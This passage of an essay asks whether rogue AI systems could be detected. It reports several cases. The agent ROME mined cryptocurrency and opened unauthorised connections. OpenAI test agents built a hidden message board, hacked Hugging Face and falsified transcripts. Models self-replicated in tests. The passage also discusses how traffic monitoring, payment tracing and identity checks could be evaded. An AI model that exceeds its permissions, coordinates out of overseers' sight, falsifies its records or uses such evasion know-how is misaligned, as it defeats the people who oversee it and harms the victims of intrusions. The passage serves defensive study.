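The other limitation is that nearly all of this research concerns traffic between an agent and a model on another machine. If a rogue AI runs its own weights on the same machine, its reasoning never crosses the network, and an observer sees only its communication with outside systems. Traffic analysis therefore works best against a rogue AI that uses a company's model, but that company can usually read the requests anyway.

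Network traffic could still help a victim detect a rogue AI. A payroll server has no obvious reason to contact an AI provider, so its owner could inspect it after a single connection. Security software on the server can also record which program looked up the provider's address and what that program did next. *Detecting Shadow AI* recommends recording this continuously, because a periodic scan can miss an agent that runs only briefly. However, software on the company's own computers cannot monitor an agent that runs entirely in the cloud.

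### How a firewall exposed ROME

Network traffic has already exposed one agent that exceeded its authority. ROME is an experimental agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write software and operate computers. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

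The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured rules for outgoing connections or a break-in by an outsider. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

Staff then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular training sessions in which the agent practised tasks by using tools and running code. The logs from those sessions showed that the agent had started the activity. It had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used its developers' accelerators to mine cryptocurrency, although its instructions did not mention these actions and its tasks did not require them.

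The team learned from the firewall alerts that something was wrong, but they needed the training logs to find the cause. An outside victim would have had the alerts without the logs, which was roughly Hugging Face's position in July 2026. The mining traffic was also easier to detect than traffic from most rogue AIs would be, because security companies have known for years what mining looks like. If ROME had used the accelerators for extra inference, its traffic might not have matched any rule.

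The case rests on the developers' own account, which doesn't say how many alerts there were or how long they took to explain. The case is still good evidence that ordinary security tools can catch an AI misbehaving on a network whose owner controls outgoing traffic and keeps records.

### Decoys for AI intruders

Searchers can also wait for agents to come to them. A honeypot is a decoy server with deliberate weaknesses that records whoever tries to break in. Legitimate users have no reason to visit it, so searchers have little innocent traffic to sort through. They still have to distinguish AI agents from human hackers and the simple programs that constantly attack servers.

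Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, ran such decoys for Palisade Research at ten internet addresses for about three months. They placed instructions in the decoys for any language model to do something unusual. A simple attack program could not follow these instructions. A human hacker might, but would need several seconds to read them and type an answer. The researchers' own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Speed alone would not have been enough to identify a language model, because most simple programs were just as fast.

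The decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and eight of them, about one in a million, came from possible AI agents. One visitor answered the hidden message in 1.7 seconds and passed both tests. Another followed the instructions but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought a person was probably typing, which would make that case a false positive.

Reworr and Volkov may also have missed some agents. An agent that ignored the message would have looked like a simple program, and the decoys covered only a small part of the internet. Their count is also old, since they published it in January 2025, well before Symantec's decoy captured the full instructions of the criminal agent Skynet.

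Newer decoys try to learn more from each visitor. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes some that create fake files and services to suit what an agent has already done, which keeps it occupied but does not identify the model behind it. Others run code on the attacker's machine, which could help with attribution. But if the agent is operating from a hijacked computer, the investigators would be breaking into an innocent person's computer.

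Agents can also recognise and avoid honeypots. Honeypots attract only agents that attack servers, so a rogue AI that rented its computing power and earned money from ordinary work might never visit one.

### Would anyone notice the weights moving?

A rogue AI that copies itself has to send its weights to another machine, unless they are already there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Palisade experiment, in which a model spread across machines in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. In the main tests, the most successful openly available model produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of its attempts, though it was copying another model's weights because it had no access to its own. Claude Opus 4, released nine months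 earlier, succeeded in 6%.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thought the tests were too easy. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the results to look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues agree that each target had one simple flaw and none of a real company's defensive layers, so the experiment can't show how often a defender would notice.

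O'Reilly also argued that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new victim would be conspicuous. The largest model that copied itself in the Palisade tests took up about 119 gigabytes, which would take at least 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. An office server that normally sends 2 gigabytes a day would be sending two months' worth of data in that time, which would set off even a crude alarm on data volume.

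An AI company's network is different, because engineers there routinely move large model files. Air and colleagues call this "legitimate overlap" and list it among the reasons detection is harder in practice than in principle. It considerably weakens O'Reilly's objection, since a large model can run only on machines with suitable accelerators, and those machines are often in places where large model files are normal. Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle to this kind of spread is probably finding such machines that are reachable and poorly defended.

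The best place to catch a transfer of model weights is probably the developer's own network. The developer knows how large its secret weights are, where it stores them and who may move them, so it can treat any unauthorized transfer as an emergency. This does not work for models that anyone may download, because their weights are already public and people download them every day.

Smaller models would be harder to detect from network traffic. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. At four bits per parameter, the weights of such a model take up about 13 gigabytes, roughly as much data as two hours of high-resolution video. An internet provider would see nothing strange in a TV box receiving that much in an evening, but it might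 find it odd for the box to send that much.

Anthropic simplified these tests too. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models completed the whole process only after Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, and that the company expected such systems to spread slowly. Geo News quotes Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief who accused Anthropic of exaggerating, as saying that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. He is disputing how urgent the threat is, and a 13-gigabyte transfer would be just as hard to spot if he is right.

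### How long human intruders go unnoticed

The evidence is better on how long companies take to find human intruders. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on dwell time, the period between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and reports a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase largely to intruders who settled in network equipment that ordinary monitoring does not cover.

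The median includes many criminals who don't want to stay hidden, such as ransomware gangs, which reveal themselves when they demand money. The median was 122 days for spies and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Both are a closer match for a rogue AI that wants to keep running. The North Koreans also resemble insurgents, because they have real accounts and do ordinary work alongside everyone else.

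If the chance of discovery were the same every month, a median of 122 days would correspond to a detection rate of about 16% a month, and a median of 14 days to about 77%. In the proposed trial with hidden servers, a monthly rate of 20% or 30% would support Ngo's view that a rogue AI would be constantly losing hardware. The 16% rate for the patient intruders in Mandiant's records is close to that range.

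But the records contain only intruders whom someone eventually found, so the true rate must be lower. They also concern break-ins, whereas a rogue AI on rented or purchased machines has no victim who might notice an intruder.

Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues contrast this with a median detection time of 10 days from an older Mandiant report; the newer figure is 14 days. An AI that made one copy an hour would have 336 by the time the median victim noticed the first, if it could find enough suitable machines, though having so many copies would also give investigators many more chances to notice one sooner.

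Late discovery also means losing evidence. Kutscher mentions one kind of malware that stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90. Investigators who find such an intruder can remove it but may never learn how it got in or where else it went. The ROME team could match its alerts to a cause because the training records still existed.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% a year earlier. In the other 48%, they depended on something like a tip from outside, even though network traffic leaves traces.

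### Hiding among legitimate agents

An insurgent's best protection is a crowd of civilians who look just like him. Legitimate AI agents protect a rogue AI in much the same way. They contact the same providers and use the same software as a rogue AI would, and they also run at night and send requests faster than a person could. Thousands of engineers ask their agents to rent servers or download models, so a network operator can't identify a rogue AI from those actions alone.

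Some AI agents that aren't rogue also behave suspiciously. *Detecting Shadow AI* is about agents that employees run on company computers without permission. These agents appear on no official list, and the employee may not want the company to know about them. A search for rogue AI would turn up many of them, much as a patrol looking for insurgents might find a smuggler's buried rifle and mistake it for an insurgent's.

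The automated traffic that a rogue AI could hide in is also growing, much faster than a city's population usually does. The security company Imperva estimated that automated programs produced 49.6% of web traffic in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Those figures include search engines and other simple programs as well as AI agents, so they are a poor guide to how many agents there are. By that estimate, about half of web traffic was already automated before agents became common. In the post that The Indian Express reports on, Anthropic expects "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", including some that no human controls.

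If the number of legitimate agents grew tenfold, a detector with the same error rate would produce ten times as many false leads. If rogue copies also grew tenfold, the share of correct flags would stay the same, but investigators would have ten times as many leads to check.

The comparison with civilians partly fails because a fighter's neighbours can protect him by keeping silent, while legitimate agents make a rogue AI harder to notice only because there are so many of them. Each legitimate agent also has an operator who can confirm what it is doing and usually has no reason to refuse. An army can't clear civilians just by asking who is responsible for each one, but something close to this might work for agents.

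### Whether identification would thin the crowd

Under an agent identification scheme, an operator would register its agent and receive a secret cryptographic key. The agent would use the key to attach proof of its identity to each request, and websites would check that proof against a public register. Websites could then set aside the agents that had identified themselves and examine the rest. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, proposed a similar system in 2025.

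The benefit would depend on how many legitimate operators took part. Suppose there are a million legitimate agents and ten rogue copies, and the rogue copies cannot obtain a valid identity. Investigators test the unidentified agents, and the test catches 99% of rogue copies but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

| Legitimate agents that identify themselves | Legitimate agents left to search | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
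|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 | 50% |

A scheme that covered nine in ten agents would save investigators a lot of work but still leave about a hundred false leads for every real one. Large companies could register their agents easily. The last 1% would probably belong to hobbyists, small firms and employees using unauthorised agents, who are the hardest to persuade to register and the most likely to look suspicious.

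The figures are also too optimistic, because websites let people in without any such proof. Websites would first have to separate unidentified agents from human visitors, who far outnumber the agents in the table, unless they required identification from everyone. That requirement would end anonymous browsing, which is a lot to give up to find a few machines.

A rogue AI might also have a valid identity, either because it stole one or because it is a registered agent that has gone beyond its instructions. ROME belonged to a known developer and was running where that developer had put it, so a register would have listed it as legitimate. American forces had the same problem in Afghanistan, where fingerprints showed who a man was but not which side he was on.

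If ROME had attacked anyone, identification would still have been useful to the victims. They could have looked up the agent's operator, who had the logs, and called them.

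## Do payments and human helpers expose it?

A rogue AI without an operator for investigators to call may still have to pay for computing and need people to do what it can't. Insurgents also depend on money and helpers.

### What al-Qaeda in Iraq wrote down

Insurgents raise much of their money near where they fight, through theft, extortion and donations, and handle a lot of it in cash. To send it further, they can use hawala, an informal system in which a broker in one town takes the cash, a partner elsewhere pays out the same amount, and the two settle the debt later. Banks may see none of this, so outsiders often depend on the group's own financial records.

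Al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI) kept detailed financial records. Benjamin Bahney and colleagues at RAND studied its 2005 and 2006 ledgers from Anbar, a province in western Iraq. The provincial administrator recorded daily income and spending and updated his books every two weeks. He moved surplus money between parts of the province, which he could do only if each part reported what it had. AQI also paid its members by family size, about $41 a month for a single man and $20 more for each dependant, so it needed lists of members and their families.

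The books showed that AQI's Anbar branch took in about $373,000 a month until May 2006 and $860,000 a month afterwards. In the first period, more than half came from selling apparently stolen goods, such as generators and construction equipment, and only 5% came from donations. Attacks rose by about one for every extra $2,700 that the branch sent to a local unit. That is much more than the price of a bomb because the money also covered wages and safe houses. The administrator never held much cash in reserve, so Bahney and colleagues thought that cutting off his income could slow the attacks, though they doubted it would end the group. Most members had evidently not joined for the money, since AQI households received an average of $1,331 a year, against $6,177 for ordinary households in Anbar, and members were nearly fifty times as likely to die violently in a given year.

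But the ledgers did not lead anyone to AQI. Marines on a routine patrol found nine documents in a ditch in January 2007. Two months later, forces of the Anbar Awakening, a tribal movement against AQI, raided a house and found a hard drive with AQI's provincial accounts. RAND thinks AQI's growing reliance on theft and threats had helped turn the tribes against it, partly because it cut into some sheikhs' own smuggling and highway robbery.

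A rogue AI can't carry banknotes, and companies that rent out accelerators usually want a card payment, a bank transfer or cryptocurrency, so some other company would have a record of its payments from the start. But the people who paid AQI were mostly its victims and had good reason to want it gone, while a rogue AI that earned its money by writing software would have customers with no such reason.

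### Renting computers without showing identification

In the 2024 discussion, Ngo called a rogue AI's payments for computing "relatively easy to stop", while another participant had just rented 24 accelerators without any identity check. Both could be right if Ngo meant that governments could stop such payments, even though sellers weren't checking who their customers were.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some training of large AI models. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders, one from January 2021 and one from October 2023. President Trump revoked the second in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted,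 based on a copy from March 2025. If Commerce has not enacted it since, American providers have no general duty to establish who is renting their servers.

Another measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was partly meant to keep China from using AI chips in data centres abroad, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that this announcement was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. Another law firm, Pillsbury, concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, though unenforced.

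Lawyers disagree a little about which controls remain. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded in 2025 that once Commerce formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, no American export control will restrict renting out computing through the cloud. Kharon, a sanctions and trade research company, reported a warning from Commerce that cloud services might need a licence if the provider knows that a Chinese company's AI model is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that asks its customers few questions will seldom know about such links.

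The European Union's AI Act regulates the companies that develop, sell and use AI systems, but it does not require cloud companies to verify who rents their machines. Since the end of 2024, however, cryptocurrency companies in the EU have had to collect information about the payer and the payee and send it with each transfer. A European exchange may therefore have more information about a rogue AI's payments than the cloud company that receives them.

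Ngo's claim therefore describes what governments could probably do more than what they have done. Even an imperfect identity check could be useful, because a rogue AI would need either a false identity, which somebody might later detect, or a person willing to lend a real one, who might later tell someone.

### A public ledger with no names in it

Most cryptocurrency leaves a much better record than cash does. A blockchain such as Bitcoin's is a public list of every payment made in the currency, with the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the approximate time. Thousands of computers hold copies. Each new block of payments contains a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it, so changing an old payment would invalidate every later fingerprint, and the other computers would reject the change. An investigator can therefore follow a payment from five years ago even if nobody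 thought it suspicious at the time.

The list does not show who owns an address, which is a string of letters and numbers that anyone can generate without giving a name. Suppose a cloud company discovers that one of its customers was a rogue AI that paid in Bitcoin.

1. The investigator looks up the address that paid and sees which addresses sent money to it.
2. If a single payment drew on two of those addresses at once, the same owner probably controlled both, so she treats them as a group.
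3. She follows the group's money back until she reaches an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money.
4. With a court order, she asks the exchange which customer sent it.

Only the last step produces a name, the one used to pass the exchange's identity check. It might belong to someone whose passport was stolen, or to a helper who lent his account. Tracing can also fail earlier. North Korean workers move their wages between currencies to make the money harder to follow, according to the tracing company Chainalysis, quoted in The Hacker News' *DPRK Operatives Impersonate Professionals on LinkedIn to Infiltrate Companies* (2026).

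Tracing payments also takes time. Chainalysis first estimated illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2023 at $24.2 billion. A year later, *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised Chainalysis's estimate for 2023 to $46.1 billion, largely because analysts had identified more illicit addresses. The payments had been public all along, but analysts had not initially recognized about half of the money as illicit.

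The company's estimate for 2025 was $154 billion, still less than 1% of all cryptocurrency transactions, according to The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain*. States caused much of the growth. *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) reports a 694% increase in the money reaching sanctioned entities. TRM Labs, a competitor, puts the illicit share at 1.2% of the volume it can attribute, down from 2.4% in 2023.

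A rogue AI's server rent would be tiny by comparison. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for each accelerator, an eight-chip server costs about $175,000 a year, or roughly $1 of every $880,000 in Chainalysis's total for 2025. The total might not include this rent, because renting a server is legal and the address would not be on anyone's list.

Investigators have an advantage where criminals use the same few services. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks with nearly 1,800 active wallets. That averages about $9 million a wallet, so identifying one can expose many clients. TRM Labs describes a system that lets police flag an address and alert exchanges immediately, so that the exchanges can respond when the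 money arrives, but somebody must first have a reason to flag the address.

### North Korea's remote workers

Thousands of North Koreans take remote jobs under false identities to earn foreign money for their government. A rogue AI that sold its labour online would be doing much the same, so these workers are probably the closest human comparison.

Estimates of the operation's size vary. Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026), citing research by the security companies IBM X-Force and Flare, reports 3,000 to 10,000 overseas workers in 2023 and revenue of about $500 million a year. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the revenue at $350 million to $800 million as of 2024. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S.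 Businesses* puts it at nearly $800 million for 2024.

Some workers earn more than $300,000 a year, enough to run an eight-chip server all year at the assumed price and have about $125,000 left. Most must earn much less. If 10,000 workers brought in $800 million, the average would be $80,000, slightly less than half the cost of running a server for a year.

The signs that exposed them were mostly technical. At Amazon, security software detected that someone was controlling a worker's laptop remotely, and analysts compared the worker's CV with those from earlier cases. According to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*, Amazon cut off the worker's access within days and says it has blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get hired since April 2024. In SlashGear's *An Amazon IT Worker Was Outed As A Fraud*, the company's security chief says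 Amazon would not have found the North Korean workers if it hadn't been looking for them.

Help Net Security's *North Korean remote workers are broadening their job hunt beyond IT* (2026) describes investigations by another security company, Huntress. At an Australian healthcare organisation, six months of login records showed that three accounts were busiest at 9 a.m. North Korean time. Two of the workers had supplied passports issued in the same city one day apart, and electricity bills with the same spelling mistakes. At a financial firm, investigators found a remote-control device on a new employee's laptop within hours of its delivery. The employee refused to show the room, and Huntress never established the employee's identity.

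Some of these clues would not work on a rogue AI. A program has no set working hours, and it needs a laptop in somebody's house only if an employer insists on sending one. Clues like the matching bills are more promising, because copies of one model might well make the same mistakes on different applications. An employer who compared the applications could then link workers who seemed unconnected.

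Other operations lasted much longer. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one that ran for more than three years, from about 2021 until October 2024. It used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, and earned over $5 million for North Korea. Two men in New Jersey, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, set up companies with no employees to receive the wages. Investigators searched eight locations in October 2024 and found more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The authorities may have known about the scheme for some of the time it was running.

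The authorities have recovered little of the money. The court ordered the two men to forfeit $600,000, and the 29 financial accounts that investigators seized held only tens of thousands of dollars. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that a man who sold stolen identities to North Korean workers forfeited more than $1.4 million. Christina Chapman, who kept their laptops in her home, had to give up $284,000 meant for the workers and pay another $176,850, the amount she had charged them, according to Fortune (2025). These sums come to about $2.5 million, or 0.3% of what the Treasury thinks North Korea earned this way in 2024. Other cases will have added to that, but they would have to be very large to raise the share much.

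Financial investigations have at least identified some of the people who move the money. The Treasury sanctioned a Vietnamese company, saying it had converted about $2.5 million for a North Korean firm between 2023 and 2025 (The Record, *US sanctions North Korea IT worker networks in Laos, Vietnam*).

Honest remote workers produce many of the same signs. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that no single indicator is reliable and that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives. It advises companies to combine several weak signs from both the personnel department and the security team. A rogue AI looking for the same jobs would hide among honest applicants, including a growing number who use AI to do their work.

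### Helpers who don't know whom they work for

North Korean workers need helpers in the country where they claim to live. The FBI says they pay Americans to keep laptops at home, appear on camera, and give fingerprints or urine samples. An AI has no body, so it would need helpers at least as much.

Unlike an insurgent, a rogue AI may have no neighbours to inform on it, but anyone it hires, pays or deceives could report it. Whether they would depends first on what they know.

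Some helpers know who is behind the work. Kejia Wang travelled to China in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people including a former classmate whom he knew to be North Korean. A helper like him could tell investigators what he knows, but he would also be confessing. He received nine years in prison, and Zhenxing Wang nearly eight. In May 2026 the Justice Department announced the seventh and eighth sentences for such helpers in five months. Sentences like these probably discourage new helpers, but they give existing ones a reason to keep quiet unless prosecutors offer leniency. The US government offers up to $5 million for information about the wider scheme, but the FBI reports that North Korean workers have threatened Americans with violence to make them continue.

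A helper who doesn't know he is working for a rogue AI has less to hide or reveal. He can't report the AI, because he thinks he works for a small company with an absent manager. The landlords of Malaysia's secret miners were in much the same position. North Korean workers also pass whole jobs to freelancers in South Asia and West Africa. Those freelancers may find it hard to tell that North Korea is involved, and the FBI says that this outsourcing may also make North Korea's role difficult for the victims to discern.

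But a helper can be useful to investigators without understanding what he has seen. He may have an address, a payment record, a set of instructions or a machine in his spare room. If he complains about unpaid wages or an odd request, investigators have a lead as long as the person who hears the complaint recognises what it means. Suppose a rogue AI has 50 unwitting helpers, and each has a 5% chance of reporting something during a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 92%. The chance that the year produces a useful lead is only 22% if the people who receive reports recognise their importance one time in ten, but 72% if they do so half the time. This example uses invented numbers and treats the helpers as independent, but it suggests that training the people who take complaints could achieve as much as finding more helpers willing to complain.

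Public warnings can help both the people recruited as helpers and the companies and platforms involved. The FBI's notice describes the job offers that North Korean workers make, so someone who accepted one in good faith may recognise it. In July 2026 the United States and ten allied countries issued a joint alert to companies and online platforms, according to Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*. A similar notice about rogue AI would be harder to write, because nobody has a confirmed case to base the warning signs on, and an honest company might also use an AI agent to hire freelancers.

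Investigators can also get recruited as helpers. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell. Anyone who recruits strangers online risks being infiltrated, much as a growing insurgent movement does. An AI could interview thousands of applicants cheaply, but it would have to judge them by what they chose to send.

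The FBI has noticed that North Korean workers now use more houses with fewer laptops in each, so that they lose less in a single raid. Wijk's separate cells would similarly limit the damage to a rogue AI from any one helper. But both arrangements need more helpers, so there are more people who might talk.

### Which of the two is more likely to fail first

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether payments or people are more likely to expose a rogue AI. In the North Korean cases, a laptop or a document usually aroused suspicion first, and payment records then helped investigators work out who else was involved. Local people turned against AQI before its accounts came to light. In both cases, financial records were more useful for learning about an organisation after it had been found than for finding it.

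Investigators could give a better answer from their own files. For every North Korean worker or helper they have identified, they could record whether the first clue came from a payment, a device, a document or a person, how long the scheme had been running, and whether the clue led to the worker or only to a helper. The sample would still omit everyone they missed, and American prosecutors would have more information about helpers in New Jersey than about workers in China.

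An experiment could avoid that problem. With permission from the authorities, researchers could have an AI agent rent servers from 200 companies and hire 200 freelancers for harmless jobs, without revealing that it was an AI. They would count how many companies asked for identification, how many noticed that the identification belonged to nobody, and how many companies or freelancers reported their doubts to someone who could investigate. The results would not apply to a rogue AI that stole its computing power and hired no one.

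The researchers could also show half the freelancers a public warning beforehand. If those freelancers reported the agent no more often than the rest, ignorance would not explain why freelancers stay quiet, and governments would do better to focus on the companies that rent out the servers. If they reported it much more often, a warning that costs almost nothing might be more useful than another unenforced rule.

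## Does anyone recognise what they have found?

When a freelancer complains or a security alarm goes off, somebody still has to work out what caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, each held part of the evidence that OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face. They didn't connect that evidence until a week after the attack ended. Both later published accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers examine its records, so the case is unusually well documented.

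### Early alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI was training and testing several models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers. It intended most of the agents to work alone and blocked many of them from the internet, but they could all fetch software from a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note on that server on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

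An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. Staff investigated the next day, found that someone had gained administrator access without permission, and took the server offline. Rebuilding it happened to erase the board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. The tests resumed on 7 July.

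OpenAI's staff knew the source of the June alarm and still misjudged it. This was probably partly because ExploitGym asks agents to behave like hackers, which makes a real break-in look much like the test.

### A message board with 1,200 users

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. One of them was Hjalmar Wijk, who had argued in 2024 that rogue AIs might survive in small, separate cells.

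Agents set up a new board on 8 July. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI used only for internal research, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had found a shortcut to the right answers, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for information about that program. The program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their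 scores.

The board was not well hidden. It took up 1.2 million of about 20 million entries in one part of the server, and METR's first inspection of the other entries suggested that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use. OpenAI had the evidence on its own machine, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what it meant.

### How the two companies found the source

Hugging Face was the first to treat the intrusion as an attack. Its monitoring system, which used a language model to sort through security alerts, flagged the break-in by connecting several of them, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack took place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its system so that a serious alert would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the response had been slower than the company wanted.

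The company locked the agents out on 13 July, but most of them had already stopped. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably shut them down. The lockout is therefore weak evidence that a company can expel a large group of agents still at full strength.

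Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, and ran it on its own hardware. The company says this let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the resulting timeline of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. Investigators recovered these actions from logs in a sandbox that the agents had used.

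On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies then found the source in four steps.

1. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual account activity on its internal server. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face.
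2. On 20 July they examined files that the agents had stored in an account with another company, and found login credentials for Hugging Face. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them.
3. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the attack.
4. It added that the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account had both turned up in its own investigation.

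*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says OpenAI realised what had happened when Hugging Face replied about the credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* raised the question of whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI might have, because its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and it had the agents' transcripts, but comparing records with Hugging Face confirmed the attack within a day.

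| What the agents did | Who noticed, and when | When someone established the source | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built a message board at OpenAI, from 12 May | An OpenAI team, late May | Late May, when the team saw an agent using it | August |
| Took control of OpenAI's internal server, from 26 June | OpenAI's staff, 5 July, after the server failed | Unclear, though staff revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July | August |
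| Broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July, by comparing records with OpenAI | 16 July, without the source; 21 July, with it |
| Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster, 19 July | OpenAI's security tool, 19 July | During the investigation of that alarm | August |

Hugging Face needed about two days to lock the agents out, but nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the discovery of its source. OpenAI could trace activity on its own machines much faster, but it had seen early signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in and did not act on them effectively.

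Other companies had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both announced that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's announcement to 30 July and the earliest of the tests to April. Outsiders learned of some of these intrusions about three months after they happened, though Anthropic may have known sooner.

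### Why this was an easy case to trace

The investigators had advantages they might not have with a rogue AI in hiding. OpenAI owned the machines the models ran on and kept transcripts of what they did, as ROME's developers had. Hugging Face kept logs too, and the two companies were willing to share what they found. If the agents had been running on an anonymous server, Hugging Face might still have found the outside account, but no developer would have called to ask about the same credentials.

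There is also no sign that the agents were trying to survive in hiding for long. When Hugging Face cancelled their access, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. Some agents did try to conceal their actions from the scoring program. METR found falsified entries, all small and easy to spot, in roughly 7% of the transcripts. It also saw attempts to delete messages on the board, but none appeared to succeed. A more capable system that successfully altered its records could mislead investigators even on a well-monitored network.

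METR could not check all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts by hand, as most were extremely long. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says these removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

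### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

A company can lock out an attacker before it knows who the attacker is, but a government deciding whether to retaliate cannot wait as easily to find out who attacked, and a mistake could start a war. RAND explored this problem in 2025 by running an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times.

Each run lasted two hours. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread worldwide, and were taking over factories.

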